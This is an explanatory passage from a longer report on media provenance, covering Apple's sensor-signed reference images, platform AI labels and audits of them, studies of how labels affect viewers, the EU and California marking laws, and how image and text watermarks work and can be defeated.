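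5. The phone requests another timestamp, which arrives at 14:09. It now has what Apple calls a secure digital negative, and stores it with the ordinary photograph.
6. The photographer chooses to develop the negative, and the phone uploads it to Private Cloud Compute, a set of Apple servers built so that not even Apple can see the data they process. The servers check the signatures and confirm that the sensor and the Secure Enclave belong to the same phone. A neural network also scores whether the data look like the output of a real sensor.
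7. The servers turn the raw data into a viewable picture. They work out the full colour of each pixel, adjust the range of brightness and compress the result to a JPEG.
8. Apple's signing service signs the JPEG, which is the finished reference image. The phone moves the negative to the deleted photos and erases it after 30 days unless the photographer rescues it.

The two timestamps prove that the photographer took the picture between 14:00 and 14:09. If the phone had lost its connection at 14:00 and regained it at 20:30, the window would be six and a half hours. Rechsteiner (2026), in *«Apple Reference Image»*, adds that if Apple cannot verify the earlier timestamp, it substitutes 31 March 2026, a date before the feature existed.

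Someone who tampers with the phone's software could feed the sensor an old timestamp or delay the request for the second one. Either would widen the window between the two timestamps, but the true time should still fall within it. C2PA's timestamps can be replaced, so they don't provide this protection.

Raw sensor data must be processed into a viewable picture. Apple does this in the cloud because processing the data on the phone would again allow the tampering that the sensor's signature guards against. Tsai (2026), in *Apple Reference Image*, quotes Apple's assurance that experts can examine the processing software. Apple also records each production version of that software in a tamper-evident public log.

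The final signature combines RSA with ML-DSA, a post-quantum method. Apple believes it is the only company to protect provenance this way. The protection is useful for photographs of abuses, which may reach a court decades later.

Horshack's method should not work in Reference mode, because a file from a memory card never passes through the sensor. If a forger finds another method, Apple can revoke a single photograph or every photograph from one sensor, whereas Nikon had to invalidate every certificate it had issued. The viewer's device holds the list of revoked pictures, so it can check a picture without revealing to anybody which one the viewer is looking at. This avoids the privacy problem with C2PA's revocation check.

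### Whom the viewer has to trust

| | Nikon Z6 III | Google Pixel 10 | iPhone 18 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it signs | After the owner has loaded a certificate | By default | Only in Reference mode |
| What it signs | The file the camera produces | The finished photograph | Raw sensor data, which Apple then develops and signs |
| What a viewer relies on | The camera's software and Nikon's certificates | The phone's software and secure hardware | The sensor, Apple's servers and Apple's signing service |
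| Who can check it | Anyone with a C2PA verifier | Anyone with a C2PA verifier | People with a recent Apple operating system |

With Apple's system, the viewer has to trust less of the phone but more of Apple. The company designs the sensor, supplies the timestamps, develops the picture, signs it, and decides which pictures to revoke. On its servers, Apple vouches only for pictures that carry a valid sensor signature, and outsiders can inspect the code. A reader commenting on a post by the security expert Bruce Schneier undersold these safeguards by objecting that Apple simply vouches for a photograph itself once someone has uploaded it.

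Apple keeps the workings of its fraud-detecting neural network secret, so outsiders cannot inspect it. Gregory, of the human rights organisation WITNESS, thinks this is defensible because publishing the details would help attackers. He also notes that Apple can revoke a whole series of photographs from one sensor if they drift too far from what the hardware should produce. A photographer with a faulty sensor might therefore lose genuine evidence and have little basis for an appeal.

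Apple had briefed Gregory before the launch, and he helped write C2PA's guiding principles and its analysis of possible harms. He calls the system a serious piece of engineering and the most reliable method of capture yet.

### Photographing a screen

A forger can still display an AI image on a good monitor and photograph it. The camera would correctly sign the light its sensor recorded. The timestamps might even make the fake more convincing, because a photograph of an old picture on a screen would carry today's date.

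Developers on Hacker News and Reddit raised this objection soon after Apple published its design, according to InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026). Apple's fraud check does not obviously answer it, because the data in such a picture come from a real sensor. Gregory points out that Apple does not say in its paper whether the check also tests for photographs of screens, as specialist camera apps have done for some time.

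Sony partly addresses the problem of signed photographs of screens by measuring depth. Digital Camera World's *Thank you, Sony! Camera Verify combats fake photos with 3D image authentication* describes a system, then in beta, that adds depth data from the sensor to the signed record. The data would reveal that a camera had photographed a monitor showing a street, because the monitor is flat while a real street has near and far parts.

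Depth data helps less when the real subject is also flat, such as a leaked document or a painting. It cannot expose a staged scene, because actors in a real street have real depth. A person or program also has to check the depth data, since a verifier that reports only whether the signature is valid would miss the fake.

### Apple's separation from C2PA

Apple gives two main reasons for not using C2PA, the industry standard. A C2PA record follows a picture through its edits, and Apple argues that an attacker can compromise any tool in that chain without the viewer being able to tell. Apple also says C2PA can tie a picture to a particular device or person.

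The first complaint is fair, but Apple avoids the problem by not recording edits. A reference image shows only what the sensor captured. If a newspaper crops or shrinks it, the signature no longer matches, and the newspaper has to supply the original for comparison. A C2PA manifest, by contrast, can at least describe the crop.

Another reader of Schneier's blog argued that Apple could have done all this within C2PA and benefited from compatibility with other companies' products. This seems plausible, since signing at the sensor or in the cloud doesn't require a private format. For now, viewing a reference image requires iOS 27, iPadOS 27 or macOS 27, although Apple has promised to let other companies offer viewers. A newspaper reader with an Android phone would have to trust someone else's report of the result. The split between Apple's format and C2PA will matter more in 2028, when a Californian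 legal requirement for camera and phone makers takes effect.

Relying on one company also affects undeveloped photographs. A photographer can keep a negative indefinitely, but could not turn it into a reference image if Apple closed the service or a government blocked access to it.

### Photographers who need to stay anonymous

People who photograph abuses need others to believe their pictures, but may be in danger if the record identifies them. About 15 years ago, after people dismissed real footage from places such as Syria as fake, WITNESS and a partner organisation began building their own camera tools, now called ProofMode. They argued that every camera should have such a mode and discussed the idea with Apple around 2016.

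C2PA does not require a photographer's name, but the software may add one. *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* (Masnick, 2026) retells a scenario from a WITNESS report. A documentary filmmaker films evidence of corporate wrongdoing and wants to pass it to reporters anonymously. She uses C2PA-enabled software because her distributors require it, and she entered her name, email address and country when she installed it. She may have forgotten this by the time she sends the footage.

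The World Privacy Forum, a research group, says C2PA is designed to carry machine-readable information about creators as well as content, which any system that supports the standard can read and analyse. An accidentally recorded name could therefore spread far beyond the first person the filmmaker sends the file to.

The three cameras reveal different things about the photographer. Nikon's service requires registration, so Nikon can presumably link a certificate to a customer. If each camera has its own certificate, anyone can also see which pictures came from the same camera, so one picture that identifies the photographer reveals who took the others. Google designed the Pixel to use a new key for every picture, which prevents this matching and weakens Apple's complaint about C2PA. A Pixel photograph can still contain the location where it was taken.

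Apple puts the same signature on every reference image, so outsiders cannot tell whether two of them came from the same phone. Schneier (2026), in *Apple's Verified Photography System*, states that the system can verify this, but Apple's paper says it cannot. The phone also requests its timestamps through a relay that hides its internet address from Apple's timestamp service.

Apple itself can link photographs taken by the same sensor. It keeps a private record of which sensor took each photograph so that it can revoke everything from one sensor. The record contains no images, but a court might order Apple to produce it, and factory records could then connect the sensor to a phone. The photographer is therefore anonymous to readers and most enemies, but not necessarily to a government with legal power over Apple.

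Attackers could also abuse revocation. A third reader of Schneier's post imagined an attacker compromising a journalist's phone so that Apple would invalidate all the evidence on it. Apple could limit the damage by revoking only the forged pictures, if it could identify them.

The greatest practical risk may be sharing a picture before it is developed. Apple's support page, quoted by another commenter, warns that a photograph shared at that stage may contain the phone's serial number and the full frame, even if the photographer had zoomed in to leave somebody out. A photographer who sends an undeveloped file to a newspaper could therefore reveal information the system was supposed to hide.

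Developing it protects the photographer but not the people in the picture. If the newspaper blurs the face of the man the soldiers were beating, the reference image still shows it. To protect him, the newspaper has to withhold the reference image, which leaves readers with no signed picture to check.

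## Labels and filters on social platforms

Few people check a photograph's signature themselves. When they see the picture on Instagram or TikTok, the platform decides whether to tell them where it came from. The platform can label the post, show it to fewer people or remove it, but first it has to work out whether AI made the picture.

### How a platform decides that AI made a post

Platforms use four kinds of evidence:

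- Disclosure by the creator. Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and LinkedIn all require people to declare realistic AI content that could mislead viewers.
- Metadata, such as a C2PA manifest in which the generator recorded that AI made the file.
- Watermarks. TikTok has tested an invisible one, which it adds to videos made with its own AI tools and to uploads that arrive with Content Credentials. According to Digital Watch's *TikTok launches new tools to manage AI-generated content*, it helps identify a video even after someone has edited or re-uploaded it.
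- Detection software that inspects the picture, video or sound.

In May 2026, YouTube began automatically labelling videos when its software detects significant photorealistic AI use and the creator has not said whether they used AI. Creators can change a label they think is wrong, unless the video came from YouTube's own AI tools or has C2PA metadata marking it as entirely AI-generated (YouTube, *Improving AI labels for viewers and creators*, 2026). Letting creators override the detector protects honest ones from false alarms, but it also lets dishonest ones remove correct labels.

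A fake can get past all of these checks. In June 2025, two days into the war between Israel and Iran, a Facebook page posing as a news source posted an AI video of ruined buildings in the Israeli city of Haifa, which drew more than 700,000 views. The case reached the Oversight Board, which can overrule Meta's decisions on individual posts. The Board's *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict* (2026) explains that Meta could automatically label only still images, by reading their metadata. A video got a label only if the person posting it disclosed the use of AI or Meta's policy staff stepped in. The page's owners did not disclose that they had used AI. Six users reported the post, but Meta did not review it. Software also sent it to outside fact-checkers, who had more posts than they could handle and never reviewed it.

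### What happens to metadata on upload

Metadata can get lost or overlooked at several points between the generator and the viewer:

1. The generator writes a note into the file that AI made it. OpenAI and Google put the note in a signed C2PA manifest. Meta AI puts it in an ordinary, unsigned metadata field that IPTC defined.
2. The user's phone, browser or editing app passes the file to the platform. Any of them may re-save the file and lose the note.
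3. The platform's software looks for the kinds of note it can read. If it finds one, the platform can label the post.
4. The platform compresses the file for viewers, which usually removes the manifest or breaks its hash.

The label then exists only on that platform. If a viewer downloads the video and posts it elsewhere, the file may contain no note for the second platform to read. The Haifa video seems to have started on TikTok before similar posts appeared on Facebook, Instagram and X. Young and colleagues recommend that platforms let people download the complete manifest or explore it with other tools, so the details survive even if the delivered file has lost them.

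### Indicator's two audits

Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, has twice tested how often platforms label AI content. In the first audit, in October 2025, it published 516 posts containing AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube over three weeks. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest did best, at 55%. Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own generators.

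TikTok labelled AI videos made with its in-app tool but no others, even though it had begun reading Content Credentials in May 2024. Fortune (2024) noted at the time that it was unclear how well TikTok enforced its existing disclosure rule.

Meta, Pinterest and TikTok would not comment on the record, but they did not dispute the findings and told Indicator that labelling was a work in progress. Google, LinkedIn and OpenAI did not reply. Andy Parsons of Adobe, one of the main people behind C2PA, acknowledged that platforms display the data inconsistently and sometimes use it only internally.

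For the second audit, in March 2026, Indicator made more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI and posted them on the same five platforms. LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105. Every platform except Instagram had improved since October.

Whether a post got a label depended on the generator, the upload device and the platform. IPTC (2026) traced much of the problem to generators and platforms using different kinds of metadata. LinkedIn read C2PA manifests but not the IPTC field, so it recognised everything from Google and OpenAI but missed Meta's output. Pinterest read both, but it could not interpret Google's more complex manifests, so it recognised output from OpenAI and Meta but missed Google's. Each platform could read the metadata of two of the three generators, which would explain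 their identical scores of 67% if the test files were split about evenly. A platform that could read the IPTC field and C2PA manifests, including Google's, would have labelled nearly every post.

Instagram read the IPTC field but not C2PA. If a third of its 105 test images came from Meta AI, its parent company's generator, it also missed at least 20 of those 35. Meta's generator did not add C2PA manifests either, although Meta sits on the C2PA steering committee.

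IPTC recommends that generators write both kinds of metadata. Its managing director, Brendan Quinn, told Indicator that platforms have the talent to implement C2PA immediately and lack only the will. The audits support his claim, since the files came from three of the largest AI companies and Indicator was not trying to fool anyone. Labelling rates for deliberate fakes are probably lower, because forgers can avoid these marks. The published results do not show how often platforms label genuine pictures as AI.

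### Billions of labels

TikTok had labelled more than 3 billion items as AI-generated by July 2026, according to C2PA (2026), which announced the figure when TikTok joined its steering committee. The total combines labels from Content Credentials, watermarks and creators, but does not show what share of TikTok's AI videos are labelled. At the rate Indicator measured in March, there would be about two unlabelled AI videos for each labelled one. The true ratio could be better, because many people use TikTok's own tools, or worse, because some people hide their use of AI.

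Meta's *Labeling AI Content* (2025) reports how often people saw and interacted with the "AI info" label over 29 days in October 2024. On Instagram, people saw the label more than 1 trillion times and tapped it, or otherwise acted on it, about 60 million times, or once in 17,000 views. On Facebook, the rate was about once in 15,000. Hardly anyone reads the details behind the label, though people can notice it without tapping it.

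### From labelling to limiting reach

During 2026 several platforms began to show some AI content to fewer people, partly because there was so much of it. Hutchinson (2026), in *Can social media platforms survive the flood of AI content?*, cites an estimate by the detection company Pangram that 41% of LinkedIn posts showed signs of AI.

| Platform | Change in 2026 | Effect on reach |
|---|---|---|
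| YouTube | Automatic detection and more prominent labels, from May | None from the label alone |
| LinkedIn | A button for reporting "AI slop", and software that looks for it, from July | LinkedIn recommends such posts less |
| Snapchat | A rule for its Spotlight video feed, from August | Snapchat does not recommend entirely AI-generated videos there |
| Instagram and Facebook | Penalties for undisclosed realistic AI content, announced on 2 December | Meta limits the post's reach, and stops recommending repeat offenders to new accounts |

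Gupta (2026), in *Seven platforms just agreed on one rule*, presents such changes as a common policy of "no human, no reach". *Seven Major Platforms Have Independently Moved to Demote AI-Generated Content* (Compare the Cloud, 2026) makes a similar claim. Both use the head of Billo, a marketplace for videos made by people, as a source, and both overstate the agreement. A YouTube label does not affect recommendations or earnings, and Reddit, one of the seven, leaves the matter to individual communities.

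X was also testing detection software in November, according to *X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels* (Hutchinson, 2026). Substack has a system that flags suspected AI content.

Meta's new rule covers images as well as video and audio. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content*, explains that a creator whose post Meta has restricted can restore its reach by disclosing the AI use or asking for a review. This gives Instagram creators who have been caught a reason to be honest, whereas Snapchat creators have a reason to hide that AI made a whole video, because they lose the recommendation if they admit it. On either platform, an undetected fake keeps its reach and still appears to be a real video.

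Detectors also flag genuine work. YPulse's *Creators are stressed about incorrect AI content labels* (2026) reports that systems at TikTok, Instagram, YouTube and Substack have wrongly flagged many creators who pride themselves on not using AI. Meta had this problem even when it relied on metadata. In 2024 it changed its label from "Made with AI" to "AI info" after users complained that the label had been applied to their own pictures. PetaPixel's *Instagram is Changing How It Labels AI Content, Again* (2024) describes another change that September, intended to better reflect how much AI a creator had used. These errors matter more now because a false flag can make a creator lose their audience.

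### What labels do to viewers

An AI label describes how someone made a picture, but viewers may take it as a judgement on whether the post is true. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 1,354 people in the United States and the European Union. Each person judged 24 posts that paired a claim with a picture. Half the claims were true, and half of the pictures in each set were AI-generated. One group saw no labels, a second saw a label on every AI picture, and another saw posts where the labelling was wrong a third of the time.

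Labels made people slightly better at rejecting false claims illustrated with AI pictures. They rejected 84.9% of these claims when the pictures were labelled and 82.1% when they were not. But people in the groups that saw labels were less likely to believe true claims illustrated with AI pictures, and more likely to believe false claims illustrated with real photographs. They seem to have taken a label as a sign that the claim was false and a missing label as a sign that it was true. They were also more likely to believe a false claim when its AI picture lacked a label.

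The researchers measured the overall effect with a statistic called sensitivity:

d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

H is the share of true claims a person believes, and FA is the share of false claims they believe. The function z converts each share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, measured in standard deviations. Someone who believes true and false claims equally often scores 0. Average sensitivity was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them. For a person who believes half of all true claims, that means believing 32% of false claims without labels and 34% with them. The drop is small and only just statistically significant (p = 0.046), so the labels may not have made people worse judges overall, but they clearly did not make them better.

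Results for text are mixed. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), a survey experiment on a representative sample of British adults, found that labels made content seem less accurate but had few wider effects. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message about a public policy, labelled as the work of an AI, labelled as the work of a human expert, or unlabelled. Nearly 95% of those who saw a label believed it, but the labels did not significantly change how persuasive or accurate people found the message, or whether they would share it. An experiment on news headlines that Höltervennhoff and colleagues cite found no extra trust in unlabelled items, so that side effect may be specific to pictures.

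People can misread Content Credentials in the same way. According to Höltervennhoff and colleagues, participants in a C2PA-funded experiment, *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions* (2023), confused the credibility of the provenance record with that of the content. A valid record could therefore make people more likely to believe a misleading picture.

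Three quarters of the people who saw labels in the picture experiment still wanted them on real platforms. Even in the group where every label was correct, 67% thought they had noticed unlabelled AI pictures. The question may have prompted that answer, but the result suggests that many people doubt genuine pictures when they know others are fake.

### The liar's dividend

The legal scholars Chesney and Citron introduced the term "liar's dividend" for the advantage that convincing fakes give to anyone who wants to deny real evidence. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026) applies it to war crimes trials, where a commander shown a video of himself giving an illegal order could say that someone had cloned his voice. He may benefit even if the judges don't believe him, because the claim can delay the trial and force an expensive dispute between experts.

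In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) tested whether politicians gain support by calling real scandals fake, using five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants read about or watched a real political scandal, followed by an invented response from the politician. When the scandal was presented as text, calling the story fake won the politician more support than apologising or staying silent. In another experiment, fact-checking eliminated the gain.

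Politicians' false claims that a scandal was fake largely failed against video, although in one experiment politicians gained support by blaming their opponents for the story. The false claims did not consistently reduce belief in the scandal, so some supporters may have mainly wanted an excuse to stand by the politician. The claims did not reduce general trust in the media either.

Video may offer less protection today than when the researchers published these results in February 2024, because ordinary viewers can no longer recognise the best AI video. People's reasons for believing a recording can also go out of date quickly. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) examines a case from Sudan in which a tweet dismissed an authentic recording as AI-generated. Most people rejected the claim because they thought the recording's inside jokes and local jargon were beyond AI at the time, an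 argument that would be less convincing now.

In 2026, the Oversight Board saw people in Iran and Venezuela deceive others by passing off AI content as real and by dismissing real footage as fake.

Platform labels can increase the liar's dividend. If a platform wrongly labels real footage as AI, anyone the footage incriminates can cite the label in their defence. Young and colleagues call deliberate attempts to cause such mistakes "reversal attacks". For example, an attacker could use an AI tool to make a trivial change to a genuine photograph, so that the tool records AI use and a platform labels the picture. Young and colleagues suggest showing viewers where in the picture the edits are, which would expose the trick to anyone who looked. However, viewers rarely open Meta's labels, and they may open these details just as rarely.

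### Leaving the decision to the platform

Filtering requires no action from users, so it can protect people who have never heard of C2PA and would ignore a label. One decision can also cover every copy of a fake if the platform recognises the copies. Meta's matching was too narrow for this in the Haifa case, and versions of the video were still circulating without labels weeks later.

A mailbox provider can look up what a domain's owner wants done with forged email, but a social platform has no such instruction from the person whose face appears in a video. If the video has no mark the platform can read, the platform has to rely on a detector. The detector may miss most compressed fakes and, because most uploads are genuine, can flag more genuine videos than fake ones.

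The platform sets the rules, applies them and usually hears the appeal. The Oversight Board found that the only detailed public description of Meta's three AI labels was in the Board's own decisions, and that Meta had not published its penalties for failing to disclose AI use. YouTube's announcement gives no error rate for its detector. Instagram acknowledged in its December announcement that its systems may make mistakes, and it will review a decision if the creator asks (Hutchinson, 2026, *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling*). Viewers have no comparable way to correct a wrong label, or a missing label on a fake.

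The companies also have mixed motives. Hutchinson (2026) observes in *Can the apps stop AI slop?* that they encourage people to use AI even as they try to limit AI content. Snapchat still recommends videos edited with its own AI tools, but LinkedIn withdrew a tool that rewrote users' posts with AI.

Platforms can avoid some of the detector's errors by checking the account instead of the content. The page behind the Haifa video had 161,000 followers and was eligible to earn money from them. When the Oversight Board asked who ran the page, Meta investigated and disabled three accounts for breaking its rules, including one for misrepresenting its owner's identity. This removed the page and the video without Meta having to determine whether AI had made the footage. The Board concluded that enforcing these rules earlier could have prevented the harm.

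## The EU and California marking laws and the watermarks they rely on

Until 2026, AI companies in Europe and the United States mostly decided for themselves whether to mark their output. Nemecek and colleagues cite a survey that found adequate watermarking in only 38% of AI image generators. Since 2 August 2026, laws in the European Union and California have required generators to mark what they produce, so that platforms and the public can check for a mark instead of judging the content.

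### Who has to mark what, and when

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers, the companies that offer AI systems, to mark generated text, pictures, sound and video in a form that software can detect. Deployers, the organisations that use these systems, must visibly label deepfakes. As the European Commission explains, they must also label AI-written text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility.

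Article 50 took effect on 2 August 2026, but a July amendment gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December to start marking. The amendment, called the Digital Omnibus on AI, is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) notes that newer systems got no such delay. An image generator launched in July therefore had four extra months to comply, while one launched on 3 August had to mark its pictures from the first day.

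California's AI Transparency Act applies to companies whose AI generators have more than a million monthly users, as the law firm Morgan Lewis explains in *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026). These companies must put a hidden mark in every picture, video and sound recording they generate, giving the system's name and version and the date. They must also offer users a visible label and give the public a free detector. If a company licenses its generator to another business and learns that the licensee has disabled the hidden mark, it must revoke the licence within 96 hours.

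| | EU | California |
|---|---|---|
| Which generators | Those offered in the EU, of any size | Those with over a million monthly users |
| Which media | Text, pictures, sound, video | Pictures, sound, video |
| Visible labels | Organisations must label deepfakes | Generators must offer users a label |
| Large platforms | A voluntary code encourages them to keep metadata | Must look for marks and show them from January 2027 |
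| Cameras and recorders | No duty under Article 50 | Must be able to mark what they capture from January 2028 |
| Penalties | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | $5,000 per violation per day |

The EU fines reported by the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) could be far larger than California's. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could owe €300 million. If a California court counted a missing detector as one violation a day, the penalty for 2 August to 5 December would be $630,000. Only state authorities can sue for the California penalty.

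California's duties may also change. When they took effect, the legislature was considering SB 1000, a bill that would remove the million-user threshold and the visible-label option.

Young and colleagues criticise California's requirement that marks be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", even though the law adds "to the extent technically feasible". They say that novices can remove visible labels and skilled attackers can remove hidden ones. They also worry that the 2027 rule for platforms, which covers any provenance data that follows a widely adopted specification, could include unsigned metadata. Anyone can edit such metadata, so a platform might display a forger's false claim.

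Other governments have made related rules. Young and colleagues describe a Chinese regulation that requires services to mark AI content, and to label it visibly if it could mislead the public. It also bans anyone from removing the labels. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires providers to tell users when realistic voices, pictures or videos come from AI. In 2025 India proposed requiring labels to cover a tenth of a picture, but it dropped that figure from the rules it adopted in February 2026. A New York law covers only advertisements that feature AI-generated performers.

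### The EU code of practice

The AI Act does not specify which marks to use. Independent experts filled in the details in the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026). Signing the code is voluntary, but signatories can use it to demonstrate compliance throughout the EU. Other companies have to show the authorities that their own methods are adequate. The European Commission (2026) lists 95 signatories to the section for providers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI.

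Signatories must normally use two marks, digitally signed metadata and a watermark, because no single technique meets all the Act's requirements. The code doesn't name a metadata standard, but IPTC (2026) concludes that only C2PA fits the description. Together the marks should survive compression, cropping, screenshots and filming of the screen, as far as technically feasible.

Plain text, such as a reply copied from a chatbot, cannot carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark. The code requires one only if the text is longer than 200 tokens (words or word fragments), or about 150 English words. The note the clerk received in August approving the fake invoice was probably too short to need one.

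The code also requires signatories to provide free detectors, open to anyone who might see the content. Signatories may restrict detectors for plain-text watermarks to experts such as journalists, researchers and regulators, because the results are less reliable.

Each company's watermark usually needs its own detector, so a fact-checker with an unlabelled picture has to try them one after another. This takes time and raises the chance of a false alarm. If 20 detectors each wrongly flag one genuine picture in 1,000, and their errors are independent, about 2% of genuine pictures will set off at least one detector. Signatories have until 2 February 2027 to make their detectors work together. They could, for example, build a shared detector or add a public signal to each picture that shows which detector to use.

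### A watermark in a picture

SynthID, Google's watermarking system, uses different methods for pictures and text. For pictures, a neural network called an encoder slightly changes pixels across the finished image, and a second network, the decoder, looks for those changes. Developers train such networks together on compressed, cropped or otherwise altered pictures, and the encoder learns to make changes that people don't notice but the decoder can still find. Google researchers reported in 2025 that SynthID had marked more than ten billion images and video frames.

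Nemecek and colleagues used Pixel Seal, a similar system from Meta, to hide the same code of 256 ones and zeros in each of 500 AI pictures. To score a picture, the decoder reads 256 digits from it and counts how many match the code. About half should match by chance in an unmarked picture, and the average in the test was 50.2%. In marked pictures, the average was 99.9%.

The researchers counted a picture as marked if at least three quarters of the digits matched. An unmarked picture has less than one chance in a million billion of reaching that score if the digits read from it are as random as coin tosses. After compression, cropping or a simulated screenshot, at least 90% of the digits still matched in every marked picture.

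### A watermark in text

Text has no pixels to adjust, so SynthID influences the language model's choice of words. Google DeepMind published the method in *Nature* in 2024. A simplified version works like this:

1. The model draws two candidates for the next word from its usual probabilities, such as "big" and "large".
2. The software combines a secret key with the previous few words to give each candidate a 0 or a 1. The numbers look random to anyone without the key.
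3. The candidate with the higher number wins. If the numbers are equal, the software picks one at random.
4. To check a text later, the detector uses the key to work out the number for each word, then calculates the share of 1s.

In unmarked text, about half the words score 1. When the two candidates are different words, the winner scores 1 three times out of four, because it scores 0 only if both candidates do. But the model often draws the same word twice, which leaves no choice and so adds no signal. If this happens 60% of the time, the expected share of 1s in marked text is 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 75% = 60%.

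A share of 60% is weak evidence in a short text because about 21% of unmarked 25-word texts would score at least that high by chance. This falls to 3% for 100 words, 0.3% for 200 and about 0.004% for 400. SynthID gets more evidence from the same text by running many rounds for each word, with new numbers each time, but it still needs enough words.

The strength of the watermark signal also depends on the type of text. If a model draws two candidates for the word after "The capital of France is", both will almost always be "Paris", so factual answers and quotations carry less signal than a story of the same length. Young and colleagues add that every method of watermarking text is vulnerable to rewording.

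### Removal and forgery

No watermark can withstand every attempt to remove it, if two assumptions hold. Zhang, Edelman and colleagues proved this in *Watermarks in the Sand* (2023). They assume that:

- the attacker can tell whether an altered output is still as good as the original
- the attacker can make small random changes that often preserve quality, and enough of them can turn the output into practically any other output of similar quality.

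The proof works because a useful watermark must be rare in content the generator did not make. If a detector flags 1% of all possible good essays on a topic, an essay picked at random from these has a 99% chance of passing as unmarked. Under the second assumption, a long enough series of changes amounts to a random pick. The attacker needs neither the secret key nor a model as capable as the one that wrote the essay.

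The theorem does not rule out watermarks that survive ordinary use, when platforms compress pictures and people crop them. Its assumptions can also fail, since an attacker may be unable to judge the quality of a long technical argument, or the changes may only ever produce close variants of the original. But both assumptions become more plausible as AI gets better at judging and editing content.

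Experiments have also removed watermarks from images and audio almost perfectly, with little loss of quality, according to research cited by Young and colleagues. They expect advanced attackers, such as those working for governments, to defeat watermarks, signed records and fingerprints.

Forging a watermark may do more harm than removing one, because an AI watermark on a genuine photograph would help liars dismiss the photograph as fake (the "liar's dividend"). A watermark normally contains no digital signature, so detecting one does not prove who put it there.

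Public detectors make both problems worse, because an attacker can use them to check whether an attempt has worked. Young and colleagues therefore want extra safeguards, such as several watermarks or separate keys, before companies open their detectors to everyone. California's law already requires public access. The EU code encourages companies to limit how often someone can query a detector, which slows attackers but may also slow newsrooms with many pictures to check. The code therefore gives media organisations and fact-checkers unlimited free access.

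### Joining the watermark to a signed record

A signed C2PA record is hard to forge but easy to lose, whereas a watermark is harder to lose but easier to forge. Young and colleagues propose linking the two:

1. The generator signs a manifest for the picture and stores a copy online.
2. It adds a watermark containing a reference number for that manifest.
3. A platform strips the manifest from the file, but the watermark remains.
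4. A verifier reads the number, fetches the stored manifest and checks its signature.

The watermark only has to lead to the record, and the signature then provides the proof. Young and colleagues would show the public a result only when a verifier finds a valid manifest, either in the file or through the watermark. They would treat a watermark without a manifest as weaker evidence and leave it to forensic investigators.

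The proposal does not stop someone who removes both the manifest and the watermark. It also requires somebody to keep billions of manifests available for years, and Young and colleagues leave open whether to keep them in one central store or many. If a forger copied a valid reference number onto a different picture, a thumbnail of the original would help viewers notice.

Linking the two marks also doesn't ensure that they agree. Nemecek and colleagues showed this in March 2026 by signing AI pictures with false records. The false records only had to leave out a field about the picture's origin, which the C2PA standard allows. The Content Authenticity Initiative's checking tool described the same picture as AI-generated when it carried an accurate record and as human-edited when it carried a false one. The tool warned that it didn't recognise the researchers' certificate, but a certificate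 from a trusted authority would have removed that warning.

People can create such a contradiction by accident. Someone might open an AI picture in an editing program, brighten it and save it with a record that lists only that edit. The watermark remains, but the standard does not require the program to look for it. Nemecek and colleagues suggest changing the standard so that programs check for watermarks before signing the record.

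The researchers' combined check caught every contradiction, but they had added the watermarks themselves and knew which code to look for. A newspaper would need access to the detectors of every major generator. The EU's February 2027 deadline could make that access practical if companies meet it.

### Thirteen companies and six detectors

In August 2026 Indicator and WITNESS tested whether companies had provided the detectors that the new laws call for. They examined thirteen companies whose traffic exceeded California's threshold, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Adobe, Midjourney, TikTok and the audio generators ElevenLabs and Suno.

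Seven of the thirteen did not appear to have a dedicated public detector. Among the other six, only one company's detector recognised every picture from its own generator. This should be the easiest case, since the company controls both the mark and the software that detects it. If a detector misses some of its own company's pictures, a negative result cannot show that a picture came from elsewhere, because the detector may have failed.

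The missing detectors seemed to break California's law, which already applied. Whether they broke EU rules was less clear in August, because existing systems had until December to comply and only signatories of the code had promised a detector. Indicator counted 82 signatories to the providers' section at the time, so 13 more have joined since. The Commission planned to start two task forces in September where signatories would share their methods.

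The EU could enforce the marking duty against most generators only from 2 December 2026. The Omnibus puts the Commission's AI Office in charge of systems, such as ChatGPT, that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and of AI built into the largest platforms. The office must send a company its preliminary findings before fining it, and may accept binding promises instead of imposing a fine. It can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover on a company that ignores its orders. California's attorney general has been able to sue since August.

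### Output that nobody marks

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computer, where they control whether the software adds a mark. Nemecek and colleagues, for example, switched off the watermark that came with Stable Diffusion XL so that it would not interfere with their own. Some of these models are very good. In the *DF26* study, LTX 2.3, an open-source generator, produced the video clips that viewers found hardest to tell from real footage.

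The EU rules apply only loosely to open models. Article 50 covers providers of complete AI systems. The code invites companies that publish a model on its own to sign, and encourages them to build the watermark into the model, which would make it harder to leave out. According to the law firm Reed Smith, the Commission's final guidelines keep open-source systems under Article 50 but distinguish them from components such as models.

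Signatories must also prohibit users from removing metadata marks, but for open-source systems a note in the documentation is enough. During the drafting, WITNESS (2026) asked for stronger requirements on open-weight models. Some companies that publish open models, including Mistral and Black Forest Labs, have signed the code.

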